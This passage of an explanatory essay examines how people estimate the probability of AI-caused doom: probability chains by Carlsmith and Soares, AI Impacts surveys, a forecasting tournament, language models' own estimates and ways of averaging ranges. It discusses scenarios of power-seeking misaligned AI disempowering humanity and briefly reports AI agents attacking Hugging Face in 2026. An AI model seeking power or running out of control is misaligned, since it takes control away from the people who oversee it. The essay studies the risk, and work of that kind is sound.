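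People also disagree about how closely the steps are linked. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, argues that rival AI systems would keep one another in check, much as rival countries and companies do now, and finds it implausible that many different systems would all fail in the same way. If five systems each have a 40% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five are is 1% if the failures are independent and 40% if they share a single cause. Carlsmith thinks there is an obvious shared cause, namely whether anybody has worked out how to align such systems at all. He adds that misaligned systems wouldn't need to cooperate to disempower humans, just as chimpanzees are disempowered even though no single human rules them. A shared cause makes widespread misalignment plausible, but much of the disagreement is about whether people with weaker, controllable AI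 tools could compete with misaligned ones, and a shared cause doesn't settle that.

### Whether doom or survival needs the chain

Soares also objects to which outcome Carlsmith made conditional on a string of events. Perhaps *survival* is what needs many things to go right. He sketches a case in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers take the problem seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might say 50%, 75% and 60%. Survival then comes to 22.5% and doom to 77.5%. (These aren't his own numbers.)

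The choice makes a large difference for anyone who answers 50% to every question. With six questions, doom is 1.6% likely if it requires all six conditions to hold, and 98.4% likely if survival does. Carlsmith tried to guard against framing effects by restating his argument as a list of ways things might turn out fine, and got 95% for safety. But on his list we are safe if *any* of his premises fails, which is the same calculation subtracted from 100%, so Soares was right not to be reassured by it.

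*AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) gives a fuller list of what has to go right. Governments must not get in the way of whoever could make AI safe, and the leading developers need enough time. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones, and nobody can leak the technology. Soares puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He accepts that the conditions are correlated, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. The chance of survival must therefore be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. It must also be at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, which he doesn't think is large after watching the American response to Covid.

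A survival chain can also leave out ways to survive. Carlsmith replied to the three-condition version that people might survive without one of the conditions, for example if a mediocre research community solved an easy version of the problem. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that Soares treated an early rogue AI's defeat of humanity as nearly certain but never listed it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who had helped to edit the post, defended the assumption by arguing that human intelligence is a low bar. He noted that in Go, only a year passed between AI's first win over a professional and the last time a professional beat the best AI. He may be right, but the premise should still have a probability. Someone who accepts the 77.5%, gives the missing premise 60% and expects survival otherwise ends up with a 46.5% chance of doom.

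Whether survival or doom requires a chain of steps depends mostly on what advanced AI would do without any special effort to make it safe. If it would seek power and win, several things must all go right for us to survive. If it would mostly do what its makers trained it to do, doom happens only after a series of failures. Choosing either framing doesn't establish which default is correct, although each makes one of them seem natural.

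### Choosing steps to suit the answer

An estimator can reach a preferred number without fiddling any individual estimate, for example by defining the risk narrowly, as a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* notes. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related complaint, that asking how we might avoid catastrophe, instead of how we might reach a state where it is very unlikely, biases the answer towards low numbers. A chain with a 2040 deadline counts a catastrophe in 2041 as a success, which is correct for a 2040 figure but can make it sound more comforting than it is.

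Robins admits that he believed p(doom) was between 1% and 5% before he started, and that his answer fell in the middle of that range. He calls this a red flag for confirmation bias and promises that he wasn't aiming for it. A commenter on his post observed that his three discounts multiply to 0.09, so his estimate could not have exceeded 9%, whatever his answers to the eleven claims. The commenter also guessed that Robins would have picked different discounts if those answers had been different. That seems likely, even if Robins was being honest. Carlsmith risked bias in the other direction, because most of the people he discussed AI risk with were friends and colleagues already concerned about it.

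### Checking a chain

The simplest precaution is to write down a direct estimate of the overall probability before multiplying anything. Suppose someone's direct estimate is 20% and their chain gives 5%. They may have left a route to doom out of the chain or set its conditional probabilities too low, or they may have made the direct estimate without considering how many things have to go wrong. If they adjust a premise until the two figures match, they lose the evidence of which mistake they made.

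It also helps to build one chain for doom and another for survival, then look at the worlds that neither covers. Carlsmith's premises give doom about 5%, and the three-condition sketch gives survival 22.5%. These could both be right, because in the other 72% or so of worlds something on each list fails. For example, alignment might be hard but people contain the damage. The probability of doom is about 5% if all of these worlds count as survival, and 77.5% if they all count as doom. Two people who disagree would do better to argue about these worlds than about the premises they share.

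Merging steps and estimating again can reveal that the original estimates were too low. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and suspected that he too was setting the later steps too low. Carlsmith proposed an even shorter chain, with one step for AGI arriving by 2070 and another for Yudkowsky and his colleagues being right about what follows. With Carlsmith's 65% for the first step and Yudkowsky's 95% for doom if he is right, a one in five chance that the pessimists are right implies about a 12% chance of doom, before counting worlds where they are wrong and doom happens anyway. Someone whose total is 5% can give the pessimists at most about an 8% chance of being right.

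## Getting the number from surveys and forecasting tournaments

Robins reached his latest figure partly by deferring to superforecasters. Many people defer, less openly, to what they believe experts think. Researchers have asked several groups of experts about p(doom), and the median estimates for this century or beyond range from 0.38% to 25%, depending on who answered and exactly what they were asked.

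### What AI researchers answer

The largest of these surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. For the latest round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. It released the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, 2,052 people (about 10%) replied. The analysis covers 1,580 of them, because AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

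Respondents got one of three versions of a question about extinction. In the general version, they estimated the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, with a mean of 18.2% and a median of 10%. Of these, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania adds in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the least worried quarter gave 1% or less and that answers ranged up to 100%, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

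The general version has no deadline, so none of this is an estimate for 2040. The answers were also 21 months old when they came out and predate the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so nobody knows what the same people would say now.

The previous round, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents and a response rate of 15% (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Answers to the general question had a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%, and the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. A version limited to the next hundred years also had a median of 5%, but its mean was 14.4%, the figure converted to 2040 earlier.

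### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

A few respondents who answer 50% or 90% raise the mean a lot, and no respondent can lower it by as much because answers can't go below 0%.

In the 2024 figures, more than half of the mean of 18.2% comes from the 26% of respondents who gave 25% or more. The 49% who gave less than 10% contributed at most about 2.7 percentage points, since half of them gave 1% or less, and the 25% who gave between 10% and 25% contributed at most 6.3 points. That leaves more than 9 points for the highest group, whose own average must have been at least about 36%. If everyone in that group had answered exactly 25%, the median would still be 10%, but the mean would be no higher than about 15%.

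The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outlying answers are, but because people tend to give round numbers, it can jump from one round number to the next when few people have changed their minds. Between 2023 and 2024, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only two percentage points. Across all three versions, the share of people giving at least 10% rose from about 46.5% to 51%. Concern did increase, but saying that researchers' p(doom) had doubled would greatly exaggerate the change.

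News reports don't all pick the same figure. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article, gives the mean and then the median. Portfolio's one-line summary is that half of AI researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and Grace and colleagues use the same kind of statistic in their abstract. This statistic is accurate, but it groups someone who says 10% with someone who says 95%, and a hasty reader may remember it as "half of AI researchers expect extinction".

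### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for the 2023 questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes, regardless of how much thought they put into their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute had tried to get more thought from participants in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, worked on the questions from June to October. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, and revised them. They also wrote out their reasons, and the institute gave prizes for good ones.

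Rewarding people for accurate forecasts about 2100 is difficult because the outcomes won't be known for decades. For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. This is meant to encourage careful thought, since predicting where a group of careful people will end up should require thinking carefully about the question yourself. However, forecasters who correctly disagree with everyone else get no reward for being right.

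In the tournament, extinction meant that AI killed everyone or reduced the world's population below 5,000, and catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
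| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

The tournament, unlike the AI Impacts survey, has forecasts for dates on either side of 2040. The experts' median for extinction by 2040 should therefore lie between 0.02% and 1.1%, and the superforecasters' between 0.0001% and 0.03%. A straight line between the two dates gives about 0.56% for the experts and 0.015% for the superforecasters. If the probability grows by the same factor each year, the figures are about 0.15% and 0.002%. All of these are far below any earlier estimate in the debate over 2040. But they leave out disempowerment, and the forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

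After months of paid debate, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was nearly eight times the superforecasters', and individual forecasts within each group differed by several orders of magnitude.

Some of the arguments were about whether AI could physically kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons might be enough, and that an AI would need to succeed only once. The sceptics' point probably helps explain why the superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2100 was more than five times as likely as extinction.

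Timing also explains part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants for some conditional probabilities, and 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered. Their median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.225% and 2%, a ratio of about nine. When they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070, the medians rose to 1% and 6%. Extending the deadline to 2200 as well raised them to 3% and 7%, a ratio of just over two. So the superforecasters were considerably more worried about AGI than their headline figure suggests, but they thought it might not arrive soon and disaster might not follow quickly.

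If that were the main reason for their low numbers, the numbers should have risen as AGI came to look closer, but they have hardly changed. The more recent superforecaster median that Robins used was 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050, compared with 0.73% for a very similar question in 2022. Yet the superforecasters on the institute's newer panel expect AGI around 2047, if it arrives this century. Either they have become more optimistic about what AGI would do, or timing mattered less than the conditional answers suggest.

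Trusting the people with the best reciprocal scores doesn't settle the matter. Among the top fifth of scorers, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts, well below the median for either group as a whole. But the experts' figure comes from only five people. Superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may partly reflect how well they know each other.

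### Newer panels, and AI models as forecasters

The institute now runs LEAP, the standing panel whose AGI forecasts appeared earlier, and also asks it about risks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts give roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without that condition, the median expert expects the number of authoritarian countries among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The 25% forecast is useful to anyone whose p(doom) includes a permanent dictatorship, because a large democracy turning authoritarian is an observable step in that direction, and the forecast covers the period to 2040. Such a change isn't doom itself, since countries can become democratic again.

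Researchers have also begun to ask AI systems for estimates. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook gives a probability of under 5% for a catastrophe by 2050, which is below the AI experts' median in the tournament, though perhaps only slightly. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, far narrower than the surveyed researchers' range of 0% to 70%.

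Counting this as 241 extra experts who agree would be a mistake, because the models have read much of the same material, quite possibly including the surveys, and 18% of their written explanations mention surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk doubts that their judgements are independent. Adding their estimates to the human surveys would mostly count the human surveys twice. More expensive models gave higher figures, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for a typical expensive one. If price is a fair guide to ability, more capable models give higher estimates, but this doesn't show that those estimates are right.

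### Who chooses to answer

About 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, so the mean for the whole group depends mostly on the people who didn't answer. Those who responded gave a mean of 18.2%. If the other 90% would have given a mean of 5%, the mean for the whole group would be about 6.3%.

Grace and colleagues addressed this worry in 2023. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they offered the $50 after a pilot showed that it raised the response rate. They then compared random samples of people who had and hadn't responded. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Neither difference seems to matter much, because the median estimate for extinction was 5% in both academia and industry,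 and well-cited authors gave similar answers to everyone else. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a long-standing interest in doom can't have dominated the sample. These checks make a gap as large as 18% against 5% harder to believe, though they don't prove that the majority who didn't respond agree with those who did, since two people with the same job and citation count may still hold different views.

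The choice of whom to invite creates a different bias. Portfolio notes that the frontier AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its invitees, so the sample probably has too few of the people closest to the most capable systems. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. Their optimism could make the surveys' timelines too short, but it isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower the surveys' p(doom).

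People who seek out the topic give much higher numbers, because few people who think the danger is negligible attend events about it or make it their career. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before the event, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts one.

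Video interviews are an even less reliable guide to what most researchers think. SMARTmania describes a series in which Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at no less than 10%. The producers admit that they found interviewees through their own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

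Interest in AI risk can't simply count as bias, however, because thinking about a subject ought to make someone better at judging it. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Concern may have prompted the thinking, or the thinking may have caused the concern. (An appendix table suggests a far larger effect, with 71% of the first group giving extremely bad outcomes more than 10%. The next table gives that group's median for those outcomes as 5%, so one of the two must be wrong.)

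### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts assigned its three versions of the extinction question at random, so any large differences between the answers come from the wording. These are the results for 2023.

| What AI Impacts asked about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
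| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row should have the lowest figures, or at least lower ones than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of several ways in which AI advances could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet its median was twice as high. The group's answers were inconsistent, although no individual contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between 47% and 51% is small, and again the round numbers make the medians look further apart than the answers were.

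A different definition of catastrophe can have a much larger effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. These estimates are far higher than the tournament's 0.35%, but both groups could be right, because here a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone caused enough damage to meet the financial threshold.

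People who write survey questions can misread the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it reported that the average expert gave a 23% probability to a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The updates to *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute corrected this claim after criticism from readers. The experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would pick it would give the scenario no chance of being the majority view.

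Questions about policy are no easier to compare. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In December 2024, AI Impacts found that 34% wanted faster progress and 34% wanted slower. Opinion may well have shifted after a summer of runaway agents. But AI Impacts asked what worldwide rate of progress would make people most optimistic, and a researcher could want a few companies to slow down without wanting less progress overall. Neither result gives a p(doom), and someone who puts it at 2% might support a slowdown as firmly as someone who puts it at 40%.

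### Percentages, odds and boxes to fill in

The format of the answer affects estimates even when the question is nearly the same. In 2023 every AI Impacts respondent also had to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst of the five was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question, even though the 9% assumes that such machines exist, which should make it higher. A plausible reason is that respondents dividing the 100% had to consider the good outcomes too, whereas those answering the extinction question gave a probability for extinction alone.

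Timelines show the same kind of effect, and a p(doom) for 2040 depends on them. Half of the respondents gave the chance that such machines would be feasible within a set number of years, and the other half gave the number of years until that chance reached a set level. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second, which is 2057 or 2040 counting from 2023.

Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk when asked for their main concern in their own words. This suggests that many survey percentages are answers people work out on the spot when asked. It doesn't refute the 18%, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes from day to day.

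The largest recorded effect of question format comes from research that accompanied the 2022 tournament. Grace and colleagues cite it as an extreme case, in which college graduates' answers about existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when asked for a percentage, but about 1 in 30 million when asked for odds and shown the odds of some very unlikely events as examples.

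The odds format and the examples were introduced together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the drop. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, so someone who means "very unlikely" may put 1% because no smaller answer occurs to them. But a list of freak accidents may suggest to respondents that extinction is similarly unlikely, so the lower answer isn't necessarily closer to what they believe.

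AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, so the format of a question may sway them less. Grace and colleagues also point out that the people in their survey who had thought most about AI risk, and so presumably had some practice with small probabilities, gave higher estimates. But a researcher who types 5% into a box may not have considered whether 0.5% would fit their beliefs just as well. Asking the same person for a percentage and then, some days later, for odds would show how much the format affects the answer.

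## Turning one person's range into one number

The surveys and tournaments asked for single figures, but people who aren't asked for one often give a range. The widest one commonly quoted is 10 to 90 percent. Lists of famous people's p(doom)s attribute it to both Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky, who was then helping to run Open Philanthropy, although the two meant different things by it.

Someone who gives a range of 10 to 90 percent may be unsure what the right probability is. They may instead be giving the lowest and highest of their answers to several different questions, or the range of figures they think a sensible person could hold. Or they may be politely refusing to be exact. The obvious way to turn a range into one number is to take an average, which makes sense for only some of these meanings.

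### What people mean by "10 to 90 percent"

Karnofsky's range comes from an August 2022 nearcast, his term for a forecast that assumes transformative AI arrives very soon, in a world much like today's. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over in that scenario, by which he meant anyone who put the probability below 10% or above 90%.

Karnofsky's range of 10% to 90% is a view about which figures are reasonable. His own figure was presumably somewhere inside it, but could have been 15% or 80%. The range also applies only if the scenario happens. Someone who gives the scenario a 40% chance and accepts Karnofsky's limits gets between 4 and 36 percentage points of p(doom) from it, plus whatever they allow for AI arriving in some other way. An older copy of one list gives Karnofsky's p(doom) as 50%. It isn't clear where that figure came from,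 but it happens to be the midpoint of his range.

Leike explained his thinking in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with a podcast. He didn't think p(doom) was a useful question, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on anything in the world. To give an accurate figure, he would have to "integrate over this large space" of possible futures, and he would rather ask how much people can improve things and how. The host, Rob Wiblin, then gave his own guess of more than 10% and less than 90%. He said this range made the work extremely important but not hopeless, and he was happy not to narrow it because his exact position within it would hardly affect his daily decisions. Leike said he would probably give the same range.

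Leike's range is mostly a refusal to be exact. His reason is decent for two people who had already chosen their jobs. It would be a poor reason for a government deciding whether to halt AI development, because the government might do so at 80% but not at 12%. Leike could also correct for his moods by writing down a figure every week for a few months and averaging them, since his mood on a given day isn't evidence about AI.

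The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given 5 to 50%, depending on the definition of doom. The two ends are probabilities of different events, and the number halfway between them, 27.5%, isn't the probability of either. Getting one number requires choosing a definition. If the ends depend on *conditions* instead, they can be averaged, with each weighted by the probability of its condition. Suppose someone says 10% if governments impose serious safety rules and 90% if they don't, and she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will. Her estimates already imply a p(doom) of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 90%, or 42%.

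### Why uncertainty about a probability averages out

That calculation also works for someone who is unsure what the right probability is. For example, someone tosses a fair coin and, without showing you the result, fills a bag with ten balls, of which one is black if the coin landed heads and nine are if it landed tails. You draw a ball at random, and a ticket pays you $100 if it's black. The chance of drawing black is either 10% or 90%, depending on the toss. If people repeated the whole procedure many times, including the toss, they would draw black about half the time, so the ticket is worth $50. Anyone who sells it for $10 because the probability might be 10% loses $40 on average.

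The general rule is the law of total probability. Divide the possibilities into cases $H_1$ to $H_n$, exactly one of which is true. Then

$$P(\text{doom})=\sum_i P(H_i)\,P(\text{doom}\mid H_i)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of doom in case $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight you give to that case. Together, the weights form a second-order distribution, meaning a spread of belief over possible values of a probability, and the formula gives its mean. If the possible values run continuously from 0 to 1, with density $f(\theta)$, the sum becomes an integral:

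$$P(\text{doom})=\int_0^1 \theta f(\theta)\,d\theta$$

This is the integral that Leike didn't want to do. The earlier example with easy and hard alignment was a small version of it.

In the bag example, the right probability is a fact about the balls, but it's less obvious what someone is unsure of when they are unsure of the probability of AI doom. One answer is to treat the right probability as the figure you would give if you learned something you don't know now, such as how hard alignment is. "It could be 10% or 90%" then means that you'd say 10% if you learned that alignment is easy and 90% if you learned that it's hard. Someone who can't think of anything that would move them to 90% probably doesn't give that figure much weight, and may have included it to sound humble.

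The weights are guesses too, but you can average over your uncertainty about them. Suppose you can't decide whether the 90% case deserves a weight of 20% or 40%, and you don't lean either way. Your weight is then 30%, and your p(doom) is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10%, or 34%. You can add as many levels of uncertainty as you like and still end up with one number. The argument does need weights of some kind, though, and some philosophers think a reasonable person may not have any.

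### What a scoring rule rewards

The Brier score leads to the same number by another route. Someone who is sure that a probability is $p$ gets the best expected score by reporting $p$. Now suppose that the probability is an uncertain $\theta$, with mean $\mu$. The expected score for reporting $q$ is

$$E\left[\theta(1-q)^2+(1-\theta)q^2\right]=\mu(1-q)^2+(1-\mu)q^2$$

because $\theta$ appears only to the first power. This is the earlier formula with $\mu$ in place of $p$, so the best report is now the mean. The shape of the distribution drops out completely. The same is true of the logarithmic score, which marks a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened.

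Someone who puts three quarters of her weight on 10% and one quarter on 90% has a mean of 30% and a median of 10%. She expects a Brier score of 0.21 if she reports the mean and a worse score, 0.25, if she reports the median. Reporting 50% would also give her an expected score of 0.25.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, are suspicious of turning a range into one number. They point out in a footnote that scoring rules are designed to elicit a forecaster's "true belief", on the assumption that it is a single value. When the belief is a wide range, the rules reward reporting the mean, although the median may be closer to what we ordinarily call a true belief.

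In ordinary speech, the woman in the example can honestly say "I think it's about 10%", because she is describing the case she finds most likely. But her probability of doom is 30%, so in the die test she should bet on doom rather than on a die with a 20% chance of winning.

Medians can also fail to add up to 100%. Suppose the possible outcomes are extinction, disempowerment with survivors, and neither, and someone finds three theories of AI equally plausible. Each theory gives 90% to a different outcome and 5% to each of the other two. The person's median probability for every outcome is then 5%, and the three medians total 15%. The means are 33.3% each and total 100%, as they should when one of the three outcomes has to happen.

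In their main text, Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim that goes too far. They conclude that a forecaster with a range should rationally report the higher end of it, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% for something that then happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.01% and 10%, with equal weight on each factor of ten. The median is about 0.3%, the mean is about 1.4%, and the higher end is 10%. Even with the infinite penalty, the best report is the mean. Compared with reporting the mean, reporting 10% would worsen the expected score by more than five times as much as reporting the median would.

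The mean can be several times the median when the weights have a long tail of high values, as they usually do for someone who thinks the risk is small. A listener who hears only the mean, say 1.4%, may assume this person thinks the risk is about 1.4%, when in fact the person thinks it's probably lower and might be much higher. The mean can also be lower than the median. Someone with three quarters of their weight on 90% and a quarter on 10% has a median of 90% and a mean of 70%.

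### The ends of a range don't fix the average

A person who says only "10 to 90 percent" could have a mean almost anywhere in that range. The table shows three sets of weights that fit the range.

| Weights | What they imply | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every percentage point | 80–90% is as plausible as 10–20% | 50% |
| Equal on a logarithmic scale | 30–90% is as plausible as 10–30% | 36% |
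| Three quarters on 10%, one quarter on 90% | The optimistic case is three times as likely as the pessimistic one | 30% |

The figure in the middle row is the mean of the density $1/(\theta\ln 9)$ between 0.1 and 0.9, which is 0.8/ln 9, or 0.364. A logarithmic scale treats every tripling of the risk as an equal step, which many people find natural for small probabilities. But the range for survival is also 10 to 90 percent, and if you spread your weight evenly on a logarithmic scale for survival instead, survival comes to 36% and doom to 64%. The person who said "10 to 90 percent" gave no reason to prefer either figure.

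If you have no idea whether doom will happen by 2040 and give every possibility the same probability, your answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Some people think that having no idea is a reason for 50%. They are relying on the principle of indifference, which is to give possibilities equal probabilities if you have no reason to think one likelier than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave this older rule its name in 1921. It works well for dice, because the six faces are alike and everybody agrees on how to count them.

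| Possibilities, all given equal probability | P(doom by 2040) |
|---|---|
| Doom; no doom | 50% |
| Extinction; permanent disempowerment with survivors; neither | 67% |
| No superhuman AI; superhuman AI without doom; superhuman AI with doom | 33% |
| Doom in 2027, in 2028, and so on up to 2040; no doom by then | 93% |

A person who really has no idea has no grounds for choosing between these lists either. Giving 50% to every unfamiliar threat also has alarming results when there are several. With ten independent threats, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be less than 0.1%.

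Even people who claim to have no idea usually know something relevant. They may have no view on alignment but some doubt that superhuman AI will arrive by 2040. If they then put the chance of doom at 50% if it does arrive, their total will usually be below 50%.

### Getting weights out of someone

The way to handle a wide range is to ask the person how likely they think each part of it is. People can often answer roughly, even if they don't want to give a single figure. Suppose someone who says "10 to 90 percent" divides that range into four bands.

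| Band | Weight | Midpoint | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 50% | 20% | 10 points |
| 30–50% | 25% | 40% | 10 points |
| 50–70% | 15% | 60% | 9 points |
| 70–90% | 10% | 80% | 8 points |

The total is 37%. It would be 27% if all the weight in each band were at the bottom and 47% if it were all at the top, so four crude judgements have narrowed the range from 80 points to 20. The highest band adds almost as much to the total as the lowest, though it has only a fifth of the weight, so it is worth rechecking what would have to be true for the risk to be 80% and whether there is really a one in ten chance of it.

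The person can then check the answer with the die test. If they would rather have a 25% chance of winning the prize on a die roll than win it only if doom happens, they don't believe their own 37%, and either the weights or the gut reaction should change. It's best to ask first whether the range describes doom by 2040 or doom given superhuman AI, since people asked for bands may switch to the conditional question without saying so, and high values are easier to imagine there.

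### What the average leaves out

A mean of 50% could come from equal weights on 10% and 90%, or from certainty that the process is like a fair coin. For a single bet today the two are equivalent, but evidence changes them by different amounts. Suppose the process runs once and the outcome is safe. Someone certain that the coin is fair stays at 50%. For someone who started with equal weights, a safe outcome was nine times as likely in the 10% case as in the 90% case, so the weight on the 90% case falls from 50% to 10%. The new mean is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90%, or 18%. A second safe outcome would lower it to about 11%.

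The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about this difference in the 1970s and called it resiliency, though writers on forecasting now mostly call it resilience. According to EA Forum's *Credal resilience*, a credence is more resilient the less it is expected to change in response to new evidence. A contributor to that page points out that repeated processes like coin tosses are the easy case and the idea matters most for one-off events.

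Extinction can happen only once, so we have to learn from other safe outcomes, such as companies deploying AI agents that could have seized power and didn't. Such an outcome changes the estimate more when its probability differs more between the optimistic and pessimistic cases. If a year without catastrophe was certain in the optimistic case and 99% likely in the pessimistic one, perhaps because nobody had yet built anything dangerous enough, it lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49.8%. This is why our survival has been weak evidence so far, even against very high estimates.

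You can't infer from an estimate's low resilience which way it will move. In the two-case example, a safe outcome would move the person from 50% to 18%, and a bad one would move them to 82%. They think the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average of the two later estimates is still 50%. Someone who says 50% but expects to come down to 30% after reading more should say 30% now.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving a precise estimate and stating its resilience separately. He might say "0.37" and add that he'd expect an hour's thought to move it up or down by a factor of two. Rounding to "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" to show modesty loses information and doesn't tell readers how unsure he is. Rounding 12% down to 10% also introduces an error of one sixth into every later calculation that uses it. He cites research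 in which sorting forecasts into seven bins made even mediocre forecasters less accurate, although typical forecasters' Brier scores worsened by only about 1%.

Robins did nothing wrong by this standard when he gave his p(doom) to two decimal places. But a single debate led him to more than double it, and knowing how easily it could change would help a listener more than the second decimal place.

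A commenter on Lewis's post noted that resilience depends on what evidence you have in mind. It could be what you expect to learn over the coming years, what you'd conclude if you thought harder, or what a superforecaster would say in your place. An estimate of doom can be much more resilient to one kind of evidence than to another. Another month of reading might barely change the estimate of someone who has followed the subject for a decade, but the first AI system caught trying to seize power in earnest might change it a great deal. It helps to state both the evidence and the expected change, as in "30%, and I'd expect to move about ten points if I spent a month on it".

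Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how wide the range of reasonable opinion is, and how much new information would change the estimate. An estimate can merit confidence in some of these ways but not others. In February 2025, NASA gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The evidence was good and left little room for reasonable disagreement, but the estimate was extremely sensitive to new information, and within about a week more observations had cut it to under 0.01%.

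Narayanan and Kapoor think AI forecasts rest on unreliable evidence and that reasonable opinions about them vary widely. They also think hardly any available evidence could change a person's mind about the risk, and note that few people changed theirs during the 2022 tournament. A p(doom) of 3.1% could therefore be resilient despite having weak support. An estimate can be resilient because it has strong support, or because little of the evidence anyone can currently find bears on it. A person who reports an estimate's resilience should therefore also explain what the estimate rests on.

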